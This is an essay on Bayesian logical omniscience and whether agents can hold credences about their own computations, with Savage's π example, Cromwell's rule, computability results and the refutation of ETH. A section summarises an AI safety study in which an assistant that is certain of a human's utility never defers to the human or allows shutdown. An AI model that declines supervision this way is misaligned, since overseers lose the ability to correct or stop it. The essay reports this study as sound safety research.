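# Logical omniscience and the demand for Bayesian uncertainty about one's own computations

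## Credences, computations and the charge of dogmatism

Bayesian epistemology is the study of how strongly a rational person should believe things and how evidence should change the strength of those beliefs. Bayesians measure strength of belief with numbers that must obey the laws of probability. Under these laws, a rational person is certain of every logical truth and of everything that follows logically from what they are already certain of. Philosophers call this ideal logical omniscience. Nobody comes near it; for example, a person can know the rules of chess perfectly and not know whether White can force a win, although the rules settle the answer. Doubt about what follows from things already known is called logical uncertainty, and it includes doubt about what a known computer program will output.

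Standard Bayesian theory seems to require certainty about whatever follows from logic and arithmetic, which includes the result of a fixed calculation on known inputs. Some people nevertheless hold that a rational agent should treat uncertainty about its own calculations and searches like uncertainty about the weather, assigning probabilities to the results and revising them by Bayes' rule. They consider an agent that does neither dogmatic.

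### Credences and their rules

A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the axioms of probability in a form that applies to sentences:

1. P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
2. P(T) = 1 for every logical truth T.
3. P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) whenever A and B are logically incompatible.

Probabilism is the view that rational credences obey these axioms, and credences that do are called coherent. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, the statistician Dennis Lindley (1980) describes a geneticist who knows that a plant will come up red, pink or white. If the geneticist's credence is 0.4 in red and 0.2 in pink, coherence requires a credence of 0.6 that the plant will be red or pink. The axioms do not determine the 0.4 or the 0.2. By themselves, they fix only the credences in logical truths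 such as "red or not red", which must be 1, and in contradictions, which must be 0, whoever the believer is and whatever they have seen.

Conditionalisation governs change over time. It makes use of conditional credence, the credence in a hypothesis H on the supposition that some evidence E is true:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided P(E) > 0.

When a believer learns E and nothing else, the new credence in H should equal the old credence in H given E. Take a die, with credence 1/6 in each face. On learning that it landed odd, the believer drops 2, 4 and 6 to zero and scales up the other three faces by a common factor until they sum to 1, so that each stands at 1/3. Writing P(H and E) as P(E | H) × P(H) turns the formula into Bayes' rule,

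P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

which is handier when one knows how strongly the hypothesis predicts the evidence.

The best-known argument for obeying these rules, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, appeals to betting. Assume that a person with credence a in A will pay up to $100 × a for a ticket worth $100 if A is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone with credence 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A, which add up to more than 1. This person will pay $75 for a ticket on A and $30 for a ticket on not-A. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the person spends $105, gets back $100, and loses $5 whatever happens. A set of bets that are each fair by the person's own credences but together certain to lose money is called a Dutch book. Incoherent credences expose their holder to a Dutch book, and according to the argument, this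 is a sign that something is wrong with the credences themselves. David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the argument to conditionalisation.

The betting argument faces well-known objections. A person who hates gambling may turn down both tickets, whatever their credences. And the prospect of losing $5 looks like a practical reason to change one's beliefs, whereas the argument was meant to give a reason to think them badly formed. Lindley describes another argument of de Finetti's that involves no bets. In it, a credence of x in a sentence receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if the sentence is true and x² if it is false. Credences of 0.75 in A and 0.30 in not-A then receive a total penalty of 0.1525 if A is true and 1.0525 if A is false. Credences of 0.725 and 0.275 receive 0.15125 and 1.05125, which is slightly less in both cases. De Finetti showed that any credences that violate the axioms can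 be improved in this way.

### The requirement

"The requirement" here means the claim that a rational agent must have credences about the results of its own computations and revise them by Bayes' rule, and that an agent that does not is dogmatic.

The standard example of such a result comes from L. J. Savage, a statistician whose axioms did much to establish the theory of subjective probability. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, Savage (1967) imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if computing it cost more than the prize. For example, a ticket might pay $10 if the digit is 7, while working out the digit would cost $15. Most people would value the ticket at about $1, since there are ten possible digits and they have no reason to favour any of them. Savage's ideal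 person must value it at either $10 or nothing, because the digit follows from the definition of π. Savage asked whether one could amend the theory to make "allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether paradox would follow.

The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the passage and said the problem was entirely general and had little to do with π. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restated Savage's challenge as the question of how to represent a person's uncertainty so that the person may learn something from mere thinking or computing.

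A chess player wonders whether a knight sacrifice wins against best play in the current position. The rules and the position determine the answer, and the player knows both. Similarly, a dispatcher has a table of distances between a depot and twelve delivery stops and wants the shortest route through all twelve. The table determines which of the 479,001,600 possible orders is shortest, but the dispatcher may have tried only a few thousand. Traffic and weather would add ordinary doubt, but the dispatcher would still be unsure even if the table were perfectly accurate and neither mattered.

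The requirement combines three demands, and an agent can meet some of them without meeting all three. The first is that the agent be uncertain about its computations. A student who finishes a long sum and thinks "I may have slipped somewhere" meets that demand without having any number in mind. The second is that the uncertainty take the form of probabilities. As Lindley insists, these must jointly satisfy the probability axioms, so attaching a number between 0 and 1 to each possible answer is not enough. The third is that the agent revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose the chess player starts with 0.7 that the sacrifice wins, looks two moves deeper, and now feels that 0.4 is about right. The player has had probabilities throughout, but has not conditionalised unless 0.4 equals the player's earlier conditional credence in a win, given what the deeper look revealed.

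An argument for one of these demands may not support the others. It is easy to agree that the student should allow for a mistake, but much harder to see why the allowance must be a number, or why that number must change according to Bayes' rule.

### Dogmatism and Cromwell's rule

Dogmatism here means holding a belief so that no evidence one could receive would lower one's confidence in it. A Bayesian with a credence of 1 in H is dogmatic about H in this sense. If P(H) = 1 and P(E) > 0, then P(not-H and E) = 0, so P(H and E) = P(E), and therefore P(H | E) = P(E) / P(E) = 1.

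The same reasoning keeps a credence of 0 at 0. Evidence can change any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in H is 0.999999 has odds of 999,999 to 1 in its favour, and evidence a million times likelier if H is false brings that credence down to about one half. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* makes the point using the logarithm of the odds. This is infinite for a credence of exactly 0 or 1, so only infinitely strong evidence could move someone to either value from any other credence.

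Lindley thought it "unreasonably rigid" to keep a belief whatever the evidence, and noted that the usual Bayesian rules allow it. He therefore proposed another rule, that every possible value of a quantity should get a probability above zero if there are finitely many values, and that the probability density should be above zero everywhere if the quantity is continuous. He named this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 tried to persuade the Church of Scotland to stop supporting Charles II and appealed to its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken" (Understanding Uncertainty, *Cromwell's Law*).

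Lindley's illustration shows that a forecaster can give every outcome a credence strictly between 0 and 1 and still be dogmatic, by giving no credence to some hypothesis about how the outcomes arise. A scientist watches a sequence of ones and zeros and treats it as independent tosses of a coin known to be fair. After a hundred zeros, the scientist's credence that the next digit is a one is still 1/2. These credences are coherent, but the scientist has given no weight to any bias other than 1/2, and so cannot learn that the coin is biased. A colleague who spreads credence over every possible bias does better, and after r ones in n digits expects a one next with probability of roughly r/n. But if the sequence strictly alternates, the colleague's forecast stays near 1/2, because the colleague's model doesn't allow one digit to depend on the last. A richer model can handle alternation but will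 fail on some more complicated pattern.

Cromwell's rule seems to be what a defender of the requirement needs. The charge of dogmatism is most damaging in cases like this one. Suppose the dispatcher's program searches the routes, returns one, and puts credence 1 on its being the shortest. A driver then reports a shorter route. The program had given such a report some small credence, so it can conditionalise on it, and by the one-line proof its credence in its own answer stays at 1.

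Lindley, however, ended his discussion of the rule by exempting logic, which, unlike experience, can make a probability 0 or 1. He wrote that lengthy and accurate calculation can establish the millionth digit of π, and that there "Cromwell's rule does not apply". In the version that Understanding Uncertainty takes from Lindley's later book, one should avoid a probability of 1 for anything "not demonstrable by logic to be true". The difference matters for Savage's gambler. A digit that nobody has computed is still demonstrable, so the later wording already exempts it. The earlier remark concerns what a calculation can establish, and leaves open what to believe before doing it. It also assumes that the calculation is accurate, which a person who has just finished one may have [good grounds to doubt](#).

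Arbital notes that some writers would extend the rule to logical facts. They would have to give up the second axiom, which requires every logical truth to have probability 1.

The charge also has a gap, because an agent can report no uncertainty without having a credence of 1. A second program, for example, might have no credences at all. It stores the shortest route it has found, measures any route a driver suggests, and keeps the shorter. This program would adopt the driver's route immediately, so it is not dogmatic by the definition above, although it violates every part of the requirement. The charge applies to agents that have set a credence to 1 and revise only by conditionalising. To turn it into an argument that every agent must have credences about its computations, one would have to show that agents like the second program go wrong in some other way.

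### Who asks for explicit uncertainty, and about what

Lindley divides the quantities a scientist deals with into known and unknown, and holds that the scientist should describe uncertainty about the unknown ones by probabilities. His example of an unknown quantity is the breadth of his desk. Read literally, the division also makes an uncomputed digit of π an unknown quantity. But the uncertainty he has in mind is about things one measures, since he supposes that the scientist knows logical relations between quantities, such as that the area of the desk is its length times its breadth, and he builds these into the background of every probability.

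A recent demand for explicit uncertainty comes from work on AI safety. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a game in which an AI assistant tries to maximise a human's utility, a numerical measure of what the human wants, which it must learn from the human's choices. The assistant can carry out a proposed act, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then either allows the act or switches the assistant off. The human is boundedly rational and sometimes picks the worse option because random noise disturbs each comparison. If the assistant has no uncertainty about the human's utility, deferring is never its best move, since it believes it already knows the better option and the human might choose wrongly. Uncertainty about the utility is therefore necessary for the assistant to stay under supervision,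 but it is not sufficient, because with a noisy human the assistant defers only when the expected gain outweighs the risk of a human mistake. In 1,000 simulated games, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of the utility never deferred.

All of this uncertainty is about the human. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the assistant always finds the best solution when it searches for an act to propose, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for an agent with limited computing power. Their simulations compare cruder and finer approximations to the assistant's credences about the utility, but the assistant never has a credence about whether its own approximation is good.

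Extending their result to computations would require a further argument. Deferring is worthwhile in their game because the human's choice carries information, however noisy, about a utility that the assistant does not know. The human has no comparable information about a remote digit of π, and may be worse than the assistant at finding the shortest of 479,001,600 routes. The theorem does not rule out an assistant that is very unsure what its user wants but trusts every result of its own arithmetic.

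## Why a Bayesian cannot doubt the result of a calculation

Savage's ideal gambler has to value a ticket on a digit of π at either its full $10 or nothing. The reasoning behind this applies to every calculation and has four steps:

1. A rational agent's credences obey the axioms of probability.
2. The axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1.
3. The output of a fixed program on a known input follows logically from axioms of arithmetic that the agent accepts.
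4. So a rational agent has credence 1 in the output that the program actually gives, and credence 0 in every other output.

If the argument is sound, no rational agent can meet the requirement. An agent whose credences about calculations are all 0 or 1 is dogmatic about every one of them, because conditionalising can never change those credences. An agent with credence 0.7 that a knight sacrifice wins avoids dogmatism but violates the axioms, because the rules of chess determine whether the sacrifice wins.

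### Coherence and certainty

The betting argument and de Finetti's penalty argument both support premise 1, and both apply to a gambler who is unsure about a digit of π. Suppose the digit is 7 and the gambler's credence in 7 is 0.1. The gambler will accept $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7, and will lose $9. The digit is 7 in every possible situation, so the loss is certain. De Finetti's rule also gives the gambler's credence a penalty of 0.81 in every possible situation, while a credence of 1 would receive none.

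The betting argument is less convincing here than it was for the person with credences of 0.75 and 0.30, who could have foreseen the loss by adding two numbers. The gambler can foresee the loss only by computing the digit, and a bookmaker must also know the digit to exploit the gambler. A bookmaker who knows that a horse is lame can take customers' money in the same way, but nobody concludes that the customers were irrational. The loss on the digit counts as a Dutch book only because the theory treats as possible only situations that are logically consistent with the axioms of arithmetic. Hacking's repair changes that standard of possibility, while other philosophers keep premise 1 and say that it describes only an ideal.

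Premise 2 is the second axiom. Together with the third axiom, it implies that if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). This is because A and not-B are incompatible, so P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B), which is at most 1, and P(not-B) = 1 − P(B). A coherent agent is therefore at least as confident of a conclusion as of the conjunction of its premises, and if it is certain of the premises, it is certain of the conclusion. This holds however long the proof is, and whether or not anyone has found it.

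### From logic to arithmetic

The sentence "7 + 5 = 12" is not a truth of pure logic. A logical truth stays true however one interprets its non-logical words, as "red or not red" does whatever "red" means. But "7 + 5 = 12" becomes false if one reads "+" as multiplication. The second axiom alone therefore allows a credence of 0.3 in "7 + 5 = 12". The same goes for a statement about what a program outputs, which logicians can translate into a statement about numbers.

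The objection still holds because the conditional "if the axioms of arithmetic are true, then 7 + 5 = 12" is a logical truth. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and a coherent agent must be at least as confident of the theorem as it is that all those axioms are true. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms about zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, some as simple as "x + 0 = x". If a program halts on a given input, these axioms are enough to prove which output it gives and to refute every other.

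The argument works even if the agent is not completely certain of the axioms. Suppose its credence in the seven axioms together is 0.999. Its credence in the true digit must then be at least 0.999, and its credence in any other digit at most 0.001. It must therefore price the $10 ticket at $9.99 or more if the ticket names the true digit, and at one cent or less if it does not. Savage's gambler would pay about $1, and that hesitation plainly does not come from doubting axioms such as x + 0 = x.

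Premise 3 covers only programs that halt. A program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture, and halts when it finds one, will run forever if there is no counterexample. The axioms the agent accepts may not imply that it runs forever, and in that case a coherent agent may have a credence of 0.6 that the program never halts. But the requirement is about the results of computations, and only programs that halt have results.

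### Hacking's three cases

Hacking distinguished three situations in which a person cannot calculate an answer: an algorithm exists but is impractical to use, no algorithm is known, or no algorithm is possible.

Savage's digit of π and the dispatcher's shortest route are both examples of answers that take too much work to calculate. Anyone could find the shortest route by measuring every possible order, given enough time.

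When Hacking wrote in 1967, nobody knew a general method for telling whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 went unsolved for decades until Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in 2019, in which each of the three numbers has 17 digits. Checking it takes only multiplication and addition, so the existence of a solution had always followed from the axioms of arithmetic. A coherent person who accepted those axioms in 1967 would therefore have been certain that a solution existed.

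Savage had asked whether the theory could account for the time and money that thinking takes. Hacking's other two cases suggest that this would not be enough. A mathematician in 1967 with unlimited money and time could have tried larger and larger numbers, but had no way of knowing whether the search would ever end. The axioms require a credence of 1 in all these cases whenever the answer follows from what the person accepts.

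### Whether the doubt is about words

Robert Stalnaker accepts the argument's conclusion but denies that ordinary doubts about mathematics conflict with it, because he thinks those doubts are about words. Schwarz's *Logical omniscience* gives the example of someone who walks around in a T-shirt and says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". This person is confident that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to. Similarly, someone who has never learned the word "dodecahedron" may say they don't know whether a dodecahedron has twelve faces. The sentence "a dodecahedron has twelve faces" expresses a necessary truth, but the speaker lacks only an ordinary fact about English.

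The same treatment can be applied to calculations. A person who wonders whether 347 × 288 is 99,936 would be unsure whether the expression "347 × 288" and the numeral "99,936" refer to the same number. This is contingent, because people could have used those marks differently. The person can therefore have a credence of 0.5 in the claim without breaking any axiom, and can revise it by conditionalising. If this worked for every calculation, a defender of the requirement could accept all four steps of the objection and ask for credences about expressions instead.

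Someone who can multiply already knows what each digit means, what "×" means, and how the meaning of a long expression depends on its parts. These facts imply that the two expressions refer to the same number. Because the person is certain of those facts, coherence requires certainty about what they imply, so the original objection also applies to the claim about words.

Schwarz gives two examples in which the person seems to lack no information, even about words. One is the rule that a whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Schwarz explained it to his ten-year-old daughter using a two-digit number with digits a and b. The number is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and 12 is divisible by 3, so 57 is too. His daughter already knew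 every fact in the explanation.

The other example is a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. A friend could explain afterwards that the opponent can move the bishop to a certain square, leaving the player only two replies, each of which allows mate. The player already knew that the bishop could go there and how each piece moves. This example doesn't depend on sentences either, because the mistake is a move on the board.

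Schwarz concludes that the problem in such cases is access, because the person has the information but has not put it into the form needed for the decision. He therefore doubts that it helps to allow positive credence in impossible situations. On that account, the chess player gave some credence to a situation in which the bad move was safe, either because the bishop could not move or because its move was no threat, and neither is plausible. Schwarz finds David Lewis's proposal that a mind stores information in separate fragments more promising, but thinks it too crude as it stands, because people can often combine two or three of the relevant facts but not seven or eight.

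This diagnosis is awkward for the requirement because a person whose only problem is access may have nothing to assign a probability to. But it fits the chess blunder better than it fits Savage's gambler. The player who overlooked the mate had no doubt about the move, whereas the gambler knows that the digit has not been computed yet, can list the ten possibilities, and would pay about ten times as much for a ticket worth $100 as for one worth $10. Something in the gambler's mind behaves like a credence of 0.1, whatever the right theory of it is.

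### Why no computer can be coherent about arithmetic

No machine, however fast, can meet the standard for all of arithmetic by carrying out every calculation before forming a credence.

Call an agent's credences computable if there is a program that takes any sentence of arithmetic and returns the agent's credence in it to any accuracy one asks for. Suppose an agent has computable credences that are coherent and certain of the seven Robinson axioms. One can then write a program, Contrary, designed to defeat the agent. Contrary works out, to within 0.1, the agent's credence in the sentence "Contrary outputs 1". If the figure is above 0.5, Contrary outputs 0. Otherwise it outputs 1. (A program can refer to its own code in this way, by a standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's.)

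Contrary always halts, because the agent's credences are computable. If Contrary outputs 1, the axioms imply that it does, so the agent's credence in "Contrary outputs 1" is 1 and the figure is at least 0.9. But then Contrary would have output 0. If Contrary outputs 0, the agent's credence is 0 and the figure is at most 0.1, so Contrary would have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists. Running Contrary first would not help the agent, because Contrary begins by calling the agent, so neither would finish.

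A second argument uses a famous theorem about Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers. A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Kurt Gödel and J. Barkley Rosser showed that no computable, consistent theory that extends Peano arithmetic is complete. Computable coherent credences that were certain of the Peano axioms would yield exactly such a theory, in the following way:

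1. List all the sentences of arithmetic in order, which a program can do.
2. Take the first sentence, S. Since P(S) + P(not-S) = 1, at least one of the two has a credence above 0. Compute both credences more and more accurately until one of them is visibly above 0, and accept that sentence.
3. For each later sentence, look at the credence in the sentence together with everything accepted so far, and at the credence in its negation together with everything accepted so far. These add up to the credence in what one has already accepted, which is above 0. So at least one of them is above 0, and a finite amount of computing will find it. Accept accordingly.

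The sentences the procedure accepts form a computable theory, which is complete because the procedure decides every sentence. The theory is also consistent with the Peano axioms, because coherent credences that assign 1 to the axioms assign 0 to anything that contradicts them. No theory can have all three properties, so credences of this kind cannot exist.

The same construction rules out agents that are much less confident. It works for any agent that gives the conjunction of the seven Robinson axioms some credence above 0, since no computable, consistent theory containing those axioms is complete either. A computable agent can therefore be coherent about the language of arithmetic only if its credence in that conjunction is exactly 0. Such agents exist. For example, an agent could give credence 1 to every sentence that is true in a universe with a single object, where 0 and 1 are the same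 thing, and credence 0 to the rest. These credences obey every axiom of probability and are easy to compute, but they are useless for arithmetic and leave no uncertainty about any sentence.

How inaccessible coherent credences are depends on what the agent must be certain of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam required a theory of inductive reasoning to have a language rich enough for science and probabilities accessible to the reasoner. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) start from these two conditions in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They measure accessibility by whether a formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, which is a much weaker requirement than computability. For example, a formula can express that a program never halts, but no algorithm can determine this for every program.

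In 1982, Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proposed that probability functions give credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. Mercier and colleagues prove that no formula of arithmetic can define such a function. Such a formula would also define the set of arithmetical sentences with probability 1, which is the set of arithmetical truths, and Alfred Tarski had proved that no arithmetical formula defines that set. Gaifman and Snir knew of this difficulty and counted a function as definable if a formula could define its values on simple empirical sentences. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain almost no arithmetic, so this standard removes the reason for having a rich language.

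A weaker demand requires the agent to be certain only of what it can prove. Formulas of fairly low complexity can define some of the probability functions that meet this demand, but no such function is computable. So even an agent that need not be certain of unprovable truths cannot calculate its own coherent credences.

The requirement's standard examples are easier in one respect, since a chess position allows only finitely many continuations under the modern rules and the dispatcher has only finitely many routes. Mercier and colleagues mention that computable probabilities are available for sentences in which every "for all" and "there is" has a stated upper limit. Questions about these examples can take that form, as can the question of what a program outputs within a million steps. A machine can be coherent about such questions by working out every answer, which is what Savage's theory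 required of the gambler. Mercier and colleagues reject a restriction to such sentences as far too severe for a theory of scientific reasoning.

Some formal models of ideal agents assume this kind of omniscience. Marcus Hutter's AIXI spreads its credence over all computable environments and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this type of agent to a video game player called Alexei, who may not know which game he is playing but always knows how any given game would respond to his button presses. AIXI itself is not computable. Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent that is part of its environment, and so smaller than it, will have to revise its beliefs in ways that do not fit the standard Bayesian framework.

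### Checking tautologies

Propositional logic deals only with sentences built from simple statements using "and", "or" and "not". Its logical truths, called tautologies, are the formulas that are true under every assignment of true or false to the simple statements. A program can always check whether a formula is a tautology by trying every assignment. With 30 simple statements there are 1,073,741,824 assignments, and each further statement doubles the number.

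An agent can be coherent without working out which sentences are tautologies. It can pick one truth assignment, such as the one that makes every simple statement false, and give credence 1 to every sentence that is true under it. Every tautology then gets credence 1, and the credences are quick to compute. But the agent is also certain of many sentences that are not tautologies, such as "it is not raining". If it instead follows Cromwell's rule and reserves credence 1 for tautologies, its credences are hard to compute, because it has to tell tautologies from all other sentences.

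Suppose an agent with coherent credences is certain of some complicated premise K, such as a long list of constraints on a timetable. We can then use those credences to quickly find an assignment of truth values that makes K true. We go through the simple statements in turn, giving each a truth value that leaves the agent with credence above 0 in the conjunction of all the choices made so far. The finished assignment must satisfy K, because the agent gives credence 0 to any assignment that violates it. A fast general method for computing such credences would therefore give us a fast method for satisfying any set of constraints that can be satisfied.

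Checking whether a formula is a tautology is a coNP-complete problem. It belongs to the class coNP because a "no" answer has a short proof, which is a single assignment that makes the formula false. It is complete for the class because every other problem in coNP translates efficiently into it. An efficient method for checking tautologies, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the formula's length, exists if and only if P = NP. Most experts expect that there is no such method, but whether P = NP is still an open question, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

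### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 27 years many computer scientists worked with a stronger conjecture about the same family of problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies the formula, which is made of clauses joined by "and", each joining up to three variables or their negations by "or". Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) defines the hypothesis as the claim that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. In August 2026 the best known algorithm still took about 1.307^n time, according to the web page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, which gave the hypothesis as the reason to expect nothing fundamentally better.

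The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm, found by an AI model, that solves 3-SAT in time 2^o(n), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was a simpler refutation by late November.

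The refutation makes no difference to practical calculation. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the OpenAI algorithm tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation doesn't help the dispatcher either. Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, the general form of the search for a shortest route, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

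The hypothesis is a good test of what coherence demands, because experts had published credences in closely related claims. The computer scientist Ryan Williams put only 80% on P ≠ NP in the paper *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, and 50% on the claim that two much smaller complexity classes differ, according to the blog post *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019). Fortnow, in *Computational Complexity* (2018), thought the probability of P = NP should be close to zero, not 20%.

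These credences look like a sensible Bayesian's, and they constrain one another as the axioms of probability require. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so anyone with a credence of 80% in P ≠ NP should have had at most 80% in the hypothesis. But the negation of the hypothesis is a theorem, and it already followed from the axioms of mathematics in 1999. Anyone who was coherent and certain of those axioms would have had credence 0 in the hypothesis from the day Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed it.

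Such a person could not have joined in much of the research that followed. Computer scientists supposed that the hypothesis was true to find out which other problems would then be hard. One result concerned cliques, groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. If the hypothesis held, no method for finding a clique of a given size could be much faster than trying every group of that size. A researcher might have wondered how likely some further conjecture H was on the same supposition. But for a coherent person, the formula for conditional credence is undefined here, because the supposition has credence 0.

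A coherent person would also have had no use for the evidence experts relied on. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note from about two years earlier on why he believed P ≠ NP. One reason was that many people had looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability and failed. He thought this worth noting, although it was not mathematical evidence. He was more impressed that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. Failed searches are more likely if there is nothing to find, so by Bayes' rule they should raise one's credence that no fast algorithm exists. The same failures seemed to support the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a person who started with a credence of 0.5 in it could have raised it year by year until October 2026. A coherent person's credence would have started at 0, and no number of failed searches could have raised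 it.

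## Certainty about all of logic as an ideal

Many Bayesians accept all four steps of the argument and see nothing wrong with the conclusion. They say that the axioms describe an ideally rational agent, and that people fall short of this ideal whenever they are unsure of a theorem or a digit of π. The philosophers David Christensen and Declan Smithies have defended this reply at length.

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, thinks that people ought to be logically omniscient, even though nobody can be. Smithies distinguishes this kind of ideal from a false assumption made for convenience. For example, a standard biological model of predators and prey lets the number of animals vary continuously, so that there can be 12.6 foxes. Biologists know that this is false but accept it because it makes the mathematics easier. Some Bayesians think of logical omniscience in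 the same way, as a harmless side effect of using probabilities.

### The case for the ideal

Richard Foley objected that this reasoning applies equally to empirical knowledge. Knowing every fact about the weather is also an ideal that people can come more or less close to, but nobody calls a person irrational for not knowing whether it is raining in Lima. Defenders of the ideal therefore need a reason to treat logic differently.

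Christensen supports this ideal with an example. Kelly knows that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger and that she is near one, but she doesn't put the two together. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither of them believes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen concludes that logical omniscience is the "limiting case of one of the basic ingredients of good thinking". Someone who corrected every mistake of Kelly's kind would be certain of every logical truth, but would not thereby learn empirical facts such as where the bears are.

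Smithies also imagines a demon that controls how things seem to a person. If the demon fakes the person's surroundings, the person will have many false beliefs but may still be perfectly rational. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true and the person believes them, the demon seems to have damaged the person's rationality.

Smithies defends the ideal against the objection that rationality cannot demand what nobody can do. He replies that it already demands of some individuals what they cannot do. People with Capgras delusion, for example, may be unable to stop believing that an impostor has replaced their spouse, but the belief is still irrational. He distinguishes a thin sense of "ought", which states what a standard demands, from a thick sense, which implies praise or blame and applies only to what a person is able to do. In his view, people ought to be logically omniscient only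 in the thin sense.

De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, answers the same complaint with a different account of justification. Bayesians since Ramsey have usually justified credences by the consequences of having them. De Canson proposes that a credence is rational if the agent's means of inquiry warrant it, and argues that on this account one cannot plausibly object that omniscience is too demanding. The verdict on Savage's gambler would then depend largely on whether a calculation the gambler has not done counts among the gambler's means of inquiry.

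Smithies's two standards, the ideal and the ordinary, can support opposite choices. In another of Christensen's examples, someone has proved a fairly complex theorem, checked the proof several times, and must decide whether to bet their house against a nickel that the proof is correct. By ideal standards they should accept, since they would certainly win the nickel, but by ordinary standards they should refuse. Smithies obtains the ordinary standard from the ideal one by ranking the options as an ideal agent would, removing those that the person could not choose on the basis of good enough reasoning, and taking the best of the rest. Accepting the bet is removed because a fallible person could do so only as a reckless gamble.

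### Dogramaci's objection

Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, argues that the reply fails on either meaning of "ideally rational". The phrase might describe an agent without human limits on memory, time and speed, much as physics problems describe surfaces without friction. Leaving out friction simplifies a calculation, but gives no reason to believe that surfaces are frictionless. Leaving out human limits likewise simplifies a theory of rationality, but gives no reason to accept an implausible result.

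The phrase might instead describe a person who always obeys every rule of rationality, which is what Smithies intends. Dogramaci sees no reason why such a person would have unlimited memory or calculating speed. He denies that "Calculate faster!" is a rule of rationality, and compares an agent that performs every possible calculation to someone who counts the jelly beans in every jar. He admits that he cannot derive this from firmer premises, and relies on the reader's understanding of rationality.

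Kelly's case still needs explaining. Many people think that one must at least draw every conclusion that follows in one simple step from what one knows. But chains of simple steps lead to every consequence in first-order logic, so someone who never missed a step would be logically omniscient. Dogramaci avoids this result by using Gilbert Harman's idea that a sensible person avoids cluttering the mind with consequences such as "birds fly or the moon is cheese". On this proposal, one must believe a consequence of what one knows only if one is, or ought to be, interested in it, and it is either simple or recognised as a consequence. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger, but she need not care about Fermat's Last Theorem.

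The proposal handles theorems that no one has reason to care about better than it handles Savage's gambler, who cares about the digit because he has money on it. The digit does not follow in one simple step, so Dogramaci does not require the gambler to know it. But a defender of the ideal can ask why someone who ought to care about the digit need not care about the next line of the calculation that leads to it. The natural answer is that the steps take more effort than the prize is worth. What one ought to believe would then depend on how much effort the thinking takes, which is the consideration Savage started from.

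Christensen also compares ideal rationality to perfect chess, which even Garry Kasparov can't play. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to move, whereas a believer can form no opinion. The gambler is again an awkward case for this answer, because someone facing an offer on the ticket must either accept or refuse it.

Dogramaci has a stronger objection to Smithies's account of where justification comes from. Smithies holds that each logical truth itself gives everyone justification for believing it, and that working through a proof only enables a person to use justification they already had. Dogramaci is willing to grant this, but points out that having justification for a belief may only permit a person to hold it. Probabilism requires a credence of 1 in every theorem, whereas mere permission to be certain would also allow a credence of 0.9.

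### What the reply leaves of the requirement

If the reply succeeds, an ideal agent has no doubts about its calculations to represent with credences between 0 and 1, unless it could have evidence of its own malfunction. It can learn nothing from a computation, and it is dogmatic about all of logic. Smithies counts this dogmatism as part of the ideal because he holds that nothing can defeat the justification for a logical truth.

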